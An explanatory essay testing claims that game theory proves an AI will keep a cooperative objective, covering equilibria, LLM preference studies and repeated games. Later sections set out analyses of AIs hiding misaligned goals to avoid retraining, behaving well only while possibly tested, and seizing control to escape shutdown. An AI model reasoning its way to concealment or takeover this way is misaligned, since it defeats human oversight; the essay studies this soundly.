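# Can a Nash equilibrium show that an objective is stable for a sentient or agentic system?

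## Nash equilibrium and the claim made with it

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what several decision-makers do. John Nash defined its best-known concept, the Nash equilibrium, in 1950. It is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy if the others keep theirs. Economists use it to analyse auctions and price wars, and biologists use a related concept to analyse fights between animals.

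Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a sufficiently intelligent system will settle on a benign objective, such as cooperating with humans or following the golden rule, because that objective is a Nash equilibrium. If they were right, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would become safe just by becoming smart enough. But their argument depends on the term "Nash equilibrium", which has a narrow technical meaning.

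### Games, best responses and equilibria

A *game* consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player at every *strategy profile*, which is a combination of one strategy per player. A payoff is a number, and a higher number means a better result for that player by whatever standard the modeller has chosen. The players can be people, firms, animals or programs, and the definition doesn't require them to feel or understand anything.

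The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available, given the other players' strategies. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So defection is Row's best response either way (it *strictly dominates* cooperation), and the same is true for Column.

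A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Of the four cells here, only mutual defection qualifies. From mutual cooperation, either player can go from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one player defects, the other can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. A player who deviates alone from mutual defection falls from 1 to 0, and because this is a loss rather than a tie, the equilibrium is *strict*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that any four payoffs ranked in the same order give the same equilibrium.

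Players may also randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's ordinary ("pure") strategies, and its payoff is the expected value. Randomising does not change the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting, so defecting always gives Row 1 + q more. Some other games have an equilibrium only if players can randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so for every pair of pure strategies, one player would do better by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/2.

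In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) explain the definition with what they call an announcement test. If all the players announced their strategies at once, none would want to reconsider. They also say that an equilibrium can serve as advice that remains good for each player when everyone else follows it, as a possible resting point for players who keep adjusting to one another, or as an agreement that needs no outside enforcement. In all three cases, the test is whether one player would change strategy while the others keep theirs.

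### What Nash proved, and what the proof leaves open

Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

The proof takes about a page. For any profile, Nash considered all the profiles in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies in the original profile. He said that these profiles "counter" the original, and he defined an equilibrium as a profile that counters itself. Any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, so the set of profiles that counter a given profile is convex. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so if a sequence of profiles converges and a sequence of profiles countering them also converges, the limit of the second sequence counters the limit of the first. Kakutani's fixed-point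 theorem guarantees that a mapping with these properties has some profile that belongs to its own set of countering profiles, and that profile is an equilibrium. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a way to find one.

The conditions matter. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. A player who is not certain of winning can always improve her chances by naming something bigger, and they cannot both be certain of winning, so no equilibrium exists, mixed or otherwise. The theorem does not cover this game because the list of strategies never ends. (A system that can keep rewriting itself might well have an endless list too.)

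Even where the theorem applies, it leaves open most of what a person worried about AI would want to know.

Knowing that a game has a Nash equilibrium does not tell us how many it has or which one the players will reach. Suppose two laboratories each pick one of two file formats. If both pick the first they get 2 each, if both pick the second they get 1 each, and if they differ they get nothing. Both matching choices are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each laboratory picks the first format with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of 2/3. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) note in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that a game without special coincidences among its payoffs always has an odd number of equilibria. Nash pointed out that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player expects the same payoff in every equilibrium, but that this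 need not hold in other games.

Nash's theorem also does not show that an equilibrium is good or that players will reach one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 at the only equilibrium, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Milionis and colleagues proved that for some games, no deterministic adjustment rule that remains at every equilibrium will reach one from every starting point.

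Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, whatever its players want, so the fact that one exists is uninformative. To draw a useful conclusion, a writer has to name a particular strategy profile in a particular game and check that it is an equilibrium.

### The claim as people make it

The plainest version of the claim is in Chaubard's *Perhaps the Golden Rule is a Nash Equilibrium assuming Sufficient Intelligence*, an essay responding to a talk on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Chaubard starts by observing that intelligence and empathy seem to rise together in humans and in animals such as elephants and dolphins. He then defines Nash equilibrium correctly and proposes that treating others as one would like to be treated is a stable strategy for sufficiently intelligent agents who interact over time, because cooperation and mutual respect "lead to better outcomes for all parties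 involved." He asks why intelligent machines living among humans would not then find and adopt this strategy, and on this view the danger is a machine that is not intelligent enough.

The essay lists no strategies or payoffs, and the reason it gives doesn't establish an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation does lead to a better outcome for all parties than mutual defection (3 each against 1 each), but it isn't an equilibrium. That comparison changes both players' strategies at once, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself remove the incentive to defect, because a player whose opponent cooperates still gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

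Chaubard says that the agents interact over time. Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium, but permanent defection remains one too. This second equilibrium answers his question, because a game can have many Nash equilibria and intelligent agents might be in any of them.

Developers commonly train a model by rewarding outputs that human raters like. In *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment*, Cano worries that such a model may form an internal objective that differs from the one its developers intended, and that it has a reason to hide this objective if revealing it leads to retraining or deletion. To give the model a reason to be honest, he proposes that developers respond to a disclosure with temporary restriction and further testing before anything harsher, and count the disclosure as a success. In his account, alignment holds when the system's utility from cooperating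 is at least as great as its utility from deceiving. He calls this condition strict dominance and says that it can be represented as a Nash equilibrium.

Those are three different conditions. "At least as great" allows a tie, and strict dominance does not. Dominance also requires cooperation to be the best choice under every policy the developer could adopt, while an equilibrium requires this only under the developer's actual policy. The larger gap is that Cano appeals to "suitable payoff assumptions" but never gives the developer any payoffs.

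An invented example shows why that matters. Under lenient oversight, the system gets 3 from disclosing and 2 from concealing, so Cano's inequality holds. But once the system has disclosed a bad objective, the developer gets 3 from staying lenient and 4 from immediately retraining it. The developer gains by deviating, so honest disclosure under lenient oversight is not an equilibrium. It could become one if the developer could bind itself in advance, or cared enough about what later systems would learn from the episode, but the game would have to include that commitment or concern. Cano is otherwise careful. He offers the idea as a design criterion, claims only that rewarding honesty is more stable than punishing it, and grants that punitive oversight may lead to its own stable, adversarial equilibrium.

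A third version relies on the system's doubt about whether its world is real. In the forum post *A Neglected Alignment Strategy*, Mental Maths Mentor (2026), a pseudonymous mathematics educator, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument that if advanced civilisations run very many simulations, a given observer is more likely to be inside one than outside. The educator adds that anyone able to build a superintelligence would test it in simulation first. The superintelligence therefore cannot tell whether it is in the real world or a test, and it cooperates because the testers would delete it if it defected in a test. The presence of other superintelligences does not change this, because a fellow conspirator might be a "honeypot", a decoy planted by the testers.

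A longer version, *The Simulation Gambit*, does include a payoff table. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected this version under its rule against work that relies on language models.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other is a honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| You defect | 15 | 0 | −∞ |

This is the nearest that any of the three comes to writing out a game, and it is still only half of one. The table has payoffs for "you" and none for anybody else, so there is no way to check whether the other party would want to deviate. *The Simulation Gambit* calls defection a dominated strategy, which is wrong on its own numbers, since defecting pays 5 more in each of the first two columns. (Those columns, filled in symmetrically, are a prisoner's dilemma.)

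The table supports a claim about expected value, and that claim depends on the payoff of minus infinity. If the loss is a finite 100 instead, cooperation has the higher expected value only when the chance of a honeypot is above 5/115, or about 4.3 per cent. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold drops to about half a per cent. So the argument could work for a superintelligence that fears deletion a great deal and takes the possibility of an exam seriously. But with a truly infinite loss, the argument fails if there is any chance that some examiner deletes the *cooperators*, perhaps because it is screening for boldness. Both rows then have an expected value of minus infinity, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

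So none of the three writes out a full game. There are also looser versions of the claim. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* calls cooperation a "convergent attractor" in complex systems, and *Two Minds, One World* derives the necessity of human–AI cooperation partly from "game theory alone".

### An objective is not a strategy

Even if someone fixed these problems and produced a complete game with a cooperative equilibrium, the proof would not match the claim. Equilibrium is a property of *strategies*, given the payoffs. An *objective* is what a system's choices aim at, and it helps determine those payoffs. Such a proof takes the objective as given, so it doesn't show that the objective is stable.

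For example, suppose the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma are sums of money. An egoist, whose objective is her own money, plays the game as printed and defects. An altruist, whose objective is the total that both players receive, plays a different game with the same sums of money. Mutual cooperation is worth 6 to her, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating gets her 6 instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if he defects. Between two altruists, mutual cooperation is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium and the only equilibrium.

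The calculation assumed altruism to get the payoffs, so it doesn't show that altruism is stable. The same procedure shows that mutual defection is an equilibrium for egoists, and it would also find an equilibrium for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

The forum post described cooperation as a way for a system to survive and said that it did not amount to moral alignment. Mental Maths Mentor goes further in a later comment, saying that the same work identifies the Nash equilibrium that makes effective altruism (the project of doing as much good as possible) the default position for intelligent agents. But an agent that behaves well because it may be under examination has not adopted the goal of doing as much good as possible.

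### Three claims that could be true

There are at least three ways to turn "this objective is a Nash equilibrium" into something that a proof could establish.

- **(a) Behaviour.** Given the players' objectives, the behaviour that serves them is an equilibrium.
- **(b) Contest.** The objective is itself a strategy in a larger game, where objectives compete and something other than the objective keeps score: money, offspring, or which models a developer keeps.
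- **(c) Revision.** A system that can rewrite its objective would choose to keep this one.

Each reading needs its own proof, because an objective can pass on one and fail on another. Altruism passes on (a), as the sums above show. For (b), we score the objectives by the money they earn. Two altruists earn 3 each and two egoists earn 1 each. When an altruist meets an egoist, the altruist cooperates and earns 0, while the egoist defects and earns 5. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, with "be an altruist" in place of "cooperate". Egoism is the only equilibrium of this game, so altruism fails on (b).

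Altruism also passes on reading (c). An altruist would refuse a pill that would make her an egoist, because she judges it by her current objective, the total payoff. If she took it she would defect, and the total would fall from 6 to 5 against another altruist, or from 5 to 2 against an egoist. An egoist would refuse the opposite pill, because it would lower his own payoff by 2 against an altruist and by 1 against another egoist. Both objectives survive revision, so surviving revision cannot show that intelligent systems will converge on either of them.

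That last result assumes that the other player does not react to the pill. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider what happens when others can see at least part of a system's objective and adjust to it. A system might then rewrite its objective to make its promises or threats more credible, and systems under heavy competition might converge on nearly the same objective. This argument combines readings (b) and (c) and gives some support for convergence. But the resulting objective would be the one best suited to influencing other agents, and that objective may or may not be kind.

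Cano's argument belongs under (a). He compares oversight to a turbine channel, which uses a river without changing its nature, and the system's internal objective likewise stays the same. Chaubard needs (c) as well as (a), since he expects a capable AI to rewrite its own objective, as a champion who has mastered one game gets bored and moves on to philanthropy or a new field. But if boredom after mastery leads minds to drop their original objectives, he needs a further reason why they would keep the golden rule once they adopted it.

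## Identify the players and what their payoffs measure

Altruists and egoists can play for the same sums of money and have different equilibria, because they want different things. So anyone who claims that an objective is an equilibrium has to say who the players are and what their payoffs measure.

### What makes a system a player

A player needs options that an observer can list, and must choose among them consistently enough for a *utility function* to represent its choices. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the player chooses the available outcome with the highest number.

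When outcomes are certain and finite in number, two conditions guarantee that such a function exists. *Completeness* means that for any two outcomes, the system either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

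Even listing the options can be difficult. A language model asked to pick A or B can write anything, so *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness as the probability that the model answers A or B.

Games also involve uncertainty, since players rarely know what the others will do. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a system's choices among gambles maximise expected utility exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity and two more conditions:

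- *Continuity.* If the system prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. The payoff of minus infinity in *The Simulation Gambit* breaks this condition, because no gamble that includes an infinite loss is as good as a finite outcome.
- *Independence.* If the system prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, provided that the other 70 per cent is the same in both gambles.

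The resulting numbers contain more information than a ranking. If we set A at 1 and C at 0, and the system is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C, then B is worth 0.6. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. A ranking is enough to find equilibria in pure strategies, but finding equilibria in mixed strategies requires the numbers. In the earlier example of two laboratories choosing a file format, raising the better payoff from 2 to 4 doesn't change either pure equilibrium, but it lowers the probability that each laboratory picks the first format in the mixed equilibrium from 1/3 to 1/5.

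These conditions concern choices only, so even a bacterium can satisfy them.

### Four things a payoff can measure

A payoff can stand for at least four different quantities.

- *Preference revealed in choice.* The numbers summarise what the player would choose. This is the usual reading in economics and the one that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports.
- *Reproductive success.* The numbers count offspring or copies. A bacterium doesn't have to want anything for its strategy to spread.
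- *Training reward.* The numbers are scores that a training program gives to a model's behaviour and uses to adjust the model.
- *Felt welfare.* The numbers measure how good or bad the outcome feels to the player.

A proof that works for one choice of players and payoffs may fail for another. *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare* (Haller, 2024) describes a couple who own a single ticket to a sold-out concert. Each decides whether to go out or stay in. If only one goes out, that person sees the concert and the other stays home alone. If both go out, they have dinner and go to a disco, and if both stay in, they spend the evening together at home. Suppose the payoffs measure how much each person enjoys the evening, with the row player's listed first.

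| | Column goes out | Column stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes out | 4, 4 | 8, 2 |
| Row stays in | 2, 8 | 3, 3 |

If the payoffs measure enjoyment, going out is better whatever the partner does (4 against 2, or 8 against 3), so the only equilibrium is for both to go out. If each partner instead cares only about the other's enjoyment, Row looks at the second number in each cell, and staying in is better whatever Column does (8 against 4, or 3 against 2). The same is true for Column, so both stay in.

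Their evening at home is an equilibrium if payoffs measure preference. It is not one if payoffs measure felt welfare, because either partner could go from 3 to 8 by leaving for the concert. (Both would also have had a better evening if neither had been so considerate.)

### Where sentience comes in

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A game contains only players, options and payoffs, so sentience matters to it only by changing the options or the payoffs. It affects the system's payoffs if the system chooses partly to avoid suffering, and humans' payoffs if they care whether the system suffers. Sentience could also give other players the option of carrying out a threat to cause the system pain. But if a sentient system and an insentient one have the same options and preferences, and nobody else treats them differently, their games have the same equilibria.

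A player's payoffs can't be taken directly from its feelings. Even if a world that followed the golden rule would feel better, a sentient system might not choose it. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes *decision utility*, the weight that an outcome has in a choice, from *experienced utility*, the pleasure or pain that it brings. In its first example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so their decision utilities are equal even though their experienced utilities differ greatly.

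The gap also appears in people with normal memories. In one experiment, 32 participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When they could choose which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added more. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by saying that people remember an episode largely by its worst moment and its end, with almost no regard for how long it lasted.

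A more intelligent system might not make this mistake. Even people rarely make it when they compare descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side. But better forecasts of its own feelings help a system only if it aims to feel good, and sentience doesn't guarantee that it does. As Kahneman and colleagues note, natural selection favours fitness and does not necessarily produce organisms that maximise pleasure. Haller's altruists can correctly forecast how their evening would feel and still stay in. "It would feel better" therefore counts as a payoff only if we also assume that the system chooses whatever it expects to feel best.

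### Training reward and the trained system's objective

Training by reward, known as reinforcement learning, makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to aim at the reward.

Suppose that developers reward a delivery program each time a customer confirms that a parcel has arrived. The program might come to aim at delivering parcels or at getting confirmations. If every confirmation during training follows a real delivery, both objectives earn the same reward. The difference would show only later, for instance if the program found a way to send confirmations itself. A table of training rewards can therefore show which behaviour training would strengthen, but not what the finished system would choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise warn against confusing a reward model, which developers train on human feedback,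 with a language model's own values.

Some evidence suggests that a model's preferences can differ from what its training rewards. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 language models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then made them do the one they chose. The models tended to pick the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Developers want models that do tedious work and often reward them for it, so the reward doesn't readily explain this aversion. But Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they could not find out where the aversion came from.

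### Whether language models have coherent preferences

*Utility Engineering* is the best-known evidence that language models qualify as players. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, to 23 models and required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They fitted a utility function to the answers, in which each outcome's value varies randomly around an average.

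Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models' utility for a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. On open-ended questions, the largest models named their own highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time, which is well above chance.

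Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute the idea that a model's choices come from a single ranking plus independent noise. If they did, a model that picks A over B and B over C at least half the time should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time, breaks this rule without forming a cycle, so the rule is a stricter test than counting cycles. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case they broke the rule more than a single noisy ranking could explain, even when wording and option order were controlled for.

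A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, describing one model's choices took only one ranking, while describing another's took nearly five. If those rankings are competing sets of values, a single row of payoffs misdescribes the player, because each answer may come from a different set. But for one of the models, it also took nearly five rankings to describe its choices about city populations. Those questions have right answers, so some of the extra rankings probably reflect uncertainty about the facts.

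The payoffs can also depend on how the researcher asks. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used the same countries to compare answers with and without a neutral option. A hierarchy of countries appeared when the scale forced the model to take a side, which the paper treats as a limitation of forced choice. A utility function can represent indifference, but the payoffs would then be equal rather than ten to one.

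Wang and colleagues found partial support for *Utility Engineering*, using choices that the models had to act on. When models chose which questions to answer, more capable ones had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). On professional tasks, once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured the first or second position, the correlation was weak (−0.25) and compatible with no trend.

A model may rank outcomes consistently without that ranking influencing what it does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The researchers had already ranked the outcomes from each model's choices, and those rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices correctly. But blind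 judges preferred work done for a high-ranking outcome to work done for a low-ranking one only 51.2 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, its work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons.

The models probably didn't ignore the sentence about the sponsor, because their work got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no sponsor. So a model can have a coherent ranking of outcomes and still not work harder for the ones it ranks highly.

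Asking a model for its payoffs doesn't solve this problem. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose patients or defer the decision, then calculated which relative weights on false alarms, missed diagnoses and deferrals best explained the models' decisions. The models were largely but not perfectly consistent, and all of them had trouble describing those weights accurately.

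Current language models therefore qualify as players in some settings, and if the trend with capability continues, later ones will qualify in more settings. But a modeller should estimate a language model's payoffs from its choices in the same game or a very similar one.

### Berge equilibrium and the motive it adds

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, object to the individualism of Nash's framework. Leaving sentience aside, they discuss an AI that has become a "subject", meaning roughly that it acts on its own intentions, can develop its own norms, persists as the same individual and knows its own mental states first-hand. They think it is a mistake to expect such an AI to serve human goals while humans ignore its goals, because it would then have no robust reason to keep cooperating if it outgrew human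 control. They propose looking for equilibria of mutual support instead, beginning with the Berge equilibrium.

Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011), in *Mutual support in games*, define it as follows. Write s* for a strategy profile, s*ᵢ for player i's strategy in it, and s₋ᵢ for any combination of strategies that the other players might use. The profile is a *Berge equilibrium* if, for every player i and every s₋ᵢ,

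Uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(s*).

This means that if a player keeps her strategy, the others cannot raise her payoff by changing theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation meets this condition. If Row cooperates, she gets 3 when Column cooperates and 0 when he defects, so Column is already doing the best he can for her, and the same is true of Row for Column. Mutual defection does not meet it, because a defecting Row would get 5 instead of 1 if Column cooperated.

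The definition of a Berge equilibrium describes a strategy profile but doesn't explain why anyone would play it. To explain that, Colman and colleagues assume that each player wants to maximise the other's payoff and expects the same in return. They also prove that the Berge equilibria of a two-player game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with the players' payoffs swapped. So a two-player Berge equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between players who are already assumed to be altruists.

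Altruism of this kind doesn't always help, either. In the concert game, the only Berge equilibrium is for both partners to stay home, which is worth 3 to each, while the Nash equilibrium between egoists is worth 4. *Berge Equilibrium in Normal Form Static Games* (Larbani and Zhukovskii, 2017) presents the Berge equilibrium as a model of the golden rule. Following that rule leaves both partners worse off here, because each would like the other to stay home and so stays home too. Haller also shows that some games, such as matching pennies, have no Berge equilibrium in pure strategies.

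Mossakowski and Grass have better grounds for doubting that narrow self-interest describes every player. Colman and colleagues report that in most published experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, about half of people's choices are cooperative, even when players meet only once. In one experiment, participants knew that the other player had already defected. None of the control group cooperated, but 45 per cent of those whom the experimenters had led to feel empathy for that player did. Money was a poor measure of those people's payoffs, and a modeller could misjudge an AI's payoffs in the same way.

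Mossakowski and Grass say that a Berge equilibrium between humans and AI would require each side to know the other's utility function, believe that the other was trying to help it, and be able to detect defection and ensure that it damages the defector's reputation. They say that current AI development meets none of these conditions. They think that moral preferences, meaning a desire to follow one's own norms whatever the material consequences, are a more robust basis than this, because humans could not enforce an equilibrium on a system that had surpassed them.

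Payoffs can include a moral preference. Suppose that each player in the prisoner's dilemma gets a bonus of m for keeping a personal norm of cooperation. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 3 + m for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Against a defector, the player gets m for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If m is more than 2, cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If m is 1.5, each player would rather defect against a cooperator (5 rather than 4.5) and cooperate with a defector (1.5 rather than 1), so in both pure equilibria one player cooperates and the other defects.

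## Write down the game and vary its assumptions

In that last example, whoever picks the bonus m also picks the equilibrium. To test a claim that some objective is an equilibrium, we need the complete game and reasons for its numbers that don't depend on the conclusion.

### What a complete game contains

A modeller has to specify at least six things.

- *Players.* "Humanity" can be one player, or a laboratory, a regulator and a rival state can be three.
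- *Actions.* An AI that can copy itself to another server is playing a different game from one that can't.
- *Payoffs.* Each player needs a number, on a stated measure, for every way the game can go.
- *Information.* Players may not see each other's past moves or know each other's payoffs. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that failures of information are especially likely between humans and AI, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.
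- *Order of moves.* If one of the two laboratories choosing a file format could commit first, it would pick the better format and the other would match it. If they choose at the same time, they may get stuck with the worse one.
- *Horizon and discounting.* The modeller has to say how many rounds there are, whether the players know which is the last, and how much they care about later rounds. Mossakowski and Grass think that a game with one turn each is too simple to describe humans and advanced AI.

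### Payoffs chosen to fit the conclusion

The claim that a Nash equilibrium shows an objective is stable is empty without independent grounds for the payoffs, because payoffs can be chosen to make any strategy profile an equilibrium. For any profile in any set of players and strategies, we can give each player a payoff of 1 for playing its part in that profile and 0 for playing anything else, whatever the others do. A player who deviates alone then falls from 1 to 0, so the profile is a strict Nash equilibrium.

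The chosen profile is also the only equilibrium, because each player's part in it strictly dominates that player's other strategies. The profile could be universal kindness or turning the planet into paperclips. So every rule, including the golden rule, is an equilibrium of *some* game.

Independent grounds for the payoffs could come from a player's choices in a similar game, from counts of money or offspring, or from the rewards that a developer actually gives. A result is also more informative if it still holds when the payoff values change. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, only the order of the payoffs matters, so nobody has to justify their exact values.

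### The golden rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each sees the other's earlier moves. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, where the *discount factor* δ is between 0 and 1. A δ of 0.9 can mean that the players are slightly impatient, or that the game has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. A player who gets 3 in every round has a discounted total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

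A player who follows the golden rule literally cooperates whatever the other player does. Two such players are never in equilibrium, because either could defect in every round and get 5/(1 − δ) instead of 3/(1 − δ) while the other kept cooperating.

*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The other player has two ways to exploit it.

- *Defect for good.* This pays 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Steady cooperation is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.
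- *Defect once, then make amends.* This pays 5, then 0 while the other player retaliates, and then cooperation resumes. Over the same two rounds steady cooperation pays 3 + 3δ, which is at least 5 if δ is at least 2/3.

Mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3, because cooperation then does at least as well as either plan, and any longer plan only combines these two.

A player using *permanent retaliation* cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects. The other player cannot restore cooperation by making amends, so only the first calculation applies and the threshold falls to 1/2. This less forgiving strategy can therefore sustain cooperation between less patient players.

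Permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Against someone who always defects, cooperating yields 0 instead of 1 in that round and does not change the opponent's later moves.

So repetition helps Chaubard's argument for the golden rule. But the strategies that pass the test treat others the way those others have behaved, which is closer to "an eye for an eye". They also depend on the game having no known last round. If both players know that round 100 is the last, they will defect then, because there are no later rounds to affect. Cooperating in round 99 then can't lead to cooperation in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

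### When one side cannot retaliate

Both thresholds assume that each player can push the other down to 1 per round. Humans might not be able to do that to a very capable AI. Suppose that after the AI defects, the worst humans can do is hold it to v per round. Under permanent retaliation, the AI's condition for cooperating becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + vδ, or

δ ≥ 2/(5 − v).

The minimum discount factor for the AI is again 1/2 when v = 1, 2/3 when v = 2, and 0.8 when v = 2.5. Once v reaches 3, the AI does at least as well under retaliation as it did under cooperation, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation. Humans who could still withdraw would then do better to defect too, while those who depended on the AI too much to withdraw would get 0 in every round.

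Slow detection has a similar effect. If humans take ten rounds to notice a defection, the AI collects 5 in each of those rounds before they retaliate. Even if v is still 1, the condition becomes δ¹⁰ ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least 0.933.

In the repeated dilemma, patience favours cooperation, because defection brings a gain now and a loss later. A takeover could bring the loss first and the gain later, in which case patience would favour takeover. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward r per step and faces a fixed chance of shutdown at each step. At a one-off cost C, it can seize control, after which nobody can shut it down. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step and a discount factor of 0.99, cooperating is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C, so the AI does better by seizing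 control if C is less than about 49r. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth about 9.2r and seizing control is worth 9r − C, so the AI would not seize control even if C were zero.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which may make a takeover look more attractive than it is. Still, the claim that more far-sighted systems will cooperate holds in one of these games and fails in the other, and we can't tell from a system's far-sightedness which game we are in.

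### The folk theorem

Even where repetition supports cooperation, it also supports many other outcomes. This general result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it before anyone published it.

A player's floor is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on it when it responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is 1, since a player can always defect. The theorem applies to any pattern of play that gives every player an average payoff above its floor. If the players are patient enough and can see each other's moves, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs. In this equilibrium, the players follow the pattern, and if one departs from it, the others hold that player to its floor.

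For example, suppose that Row always cooperates, while Column cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. If the players are very patient, Row averages 1.5 per round and Column averages 4. With δ = 0.9, Row's total from the first round is about 15.8 if she follows the pattern and 14 if she defects. She also does better by following it in even rounds, when Column exploits her, because if she refused she would lose the 3 she gets in the next round. So this arrangement, in which Column exploits Row every second round, is a Nash equilibrium, just as mutual tit-for-tat is.

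So no single objective or code of conduct is the only equilibrium of repeated play between patient agents. Greater patience allows more kinds of cooperation and also more kinds of exploitation. Anyone who expects the players to settle on the golden rule in particular needs a separate reason for that.

### An explicit model of humans and AI

Unlike the writers in the first section, Salib and Goldstein (2026) write out the payoffs for both sides in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The players are "humans" and "AIs", each treated as a single decision-maker. The AIs' goals differ somewhat from ours, and their power is roughly human-level, so either side could win a conflict. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The humans' payoff is listed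 first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

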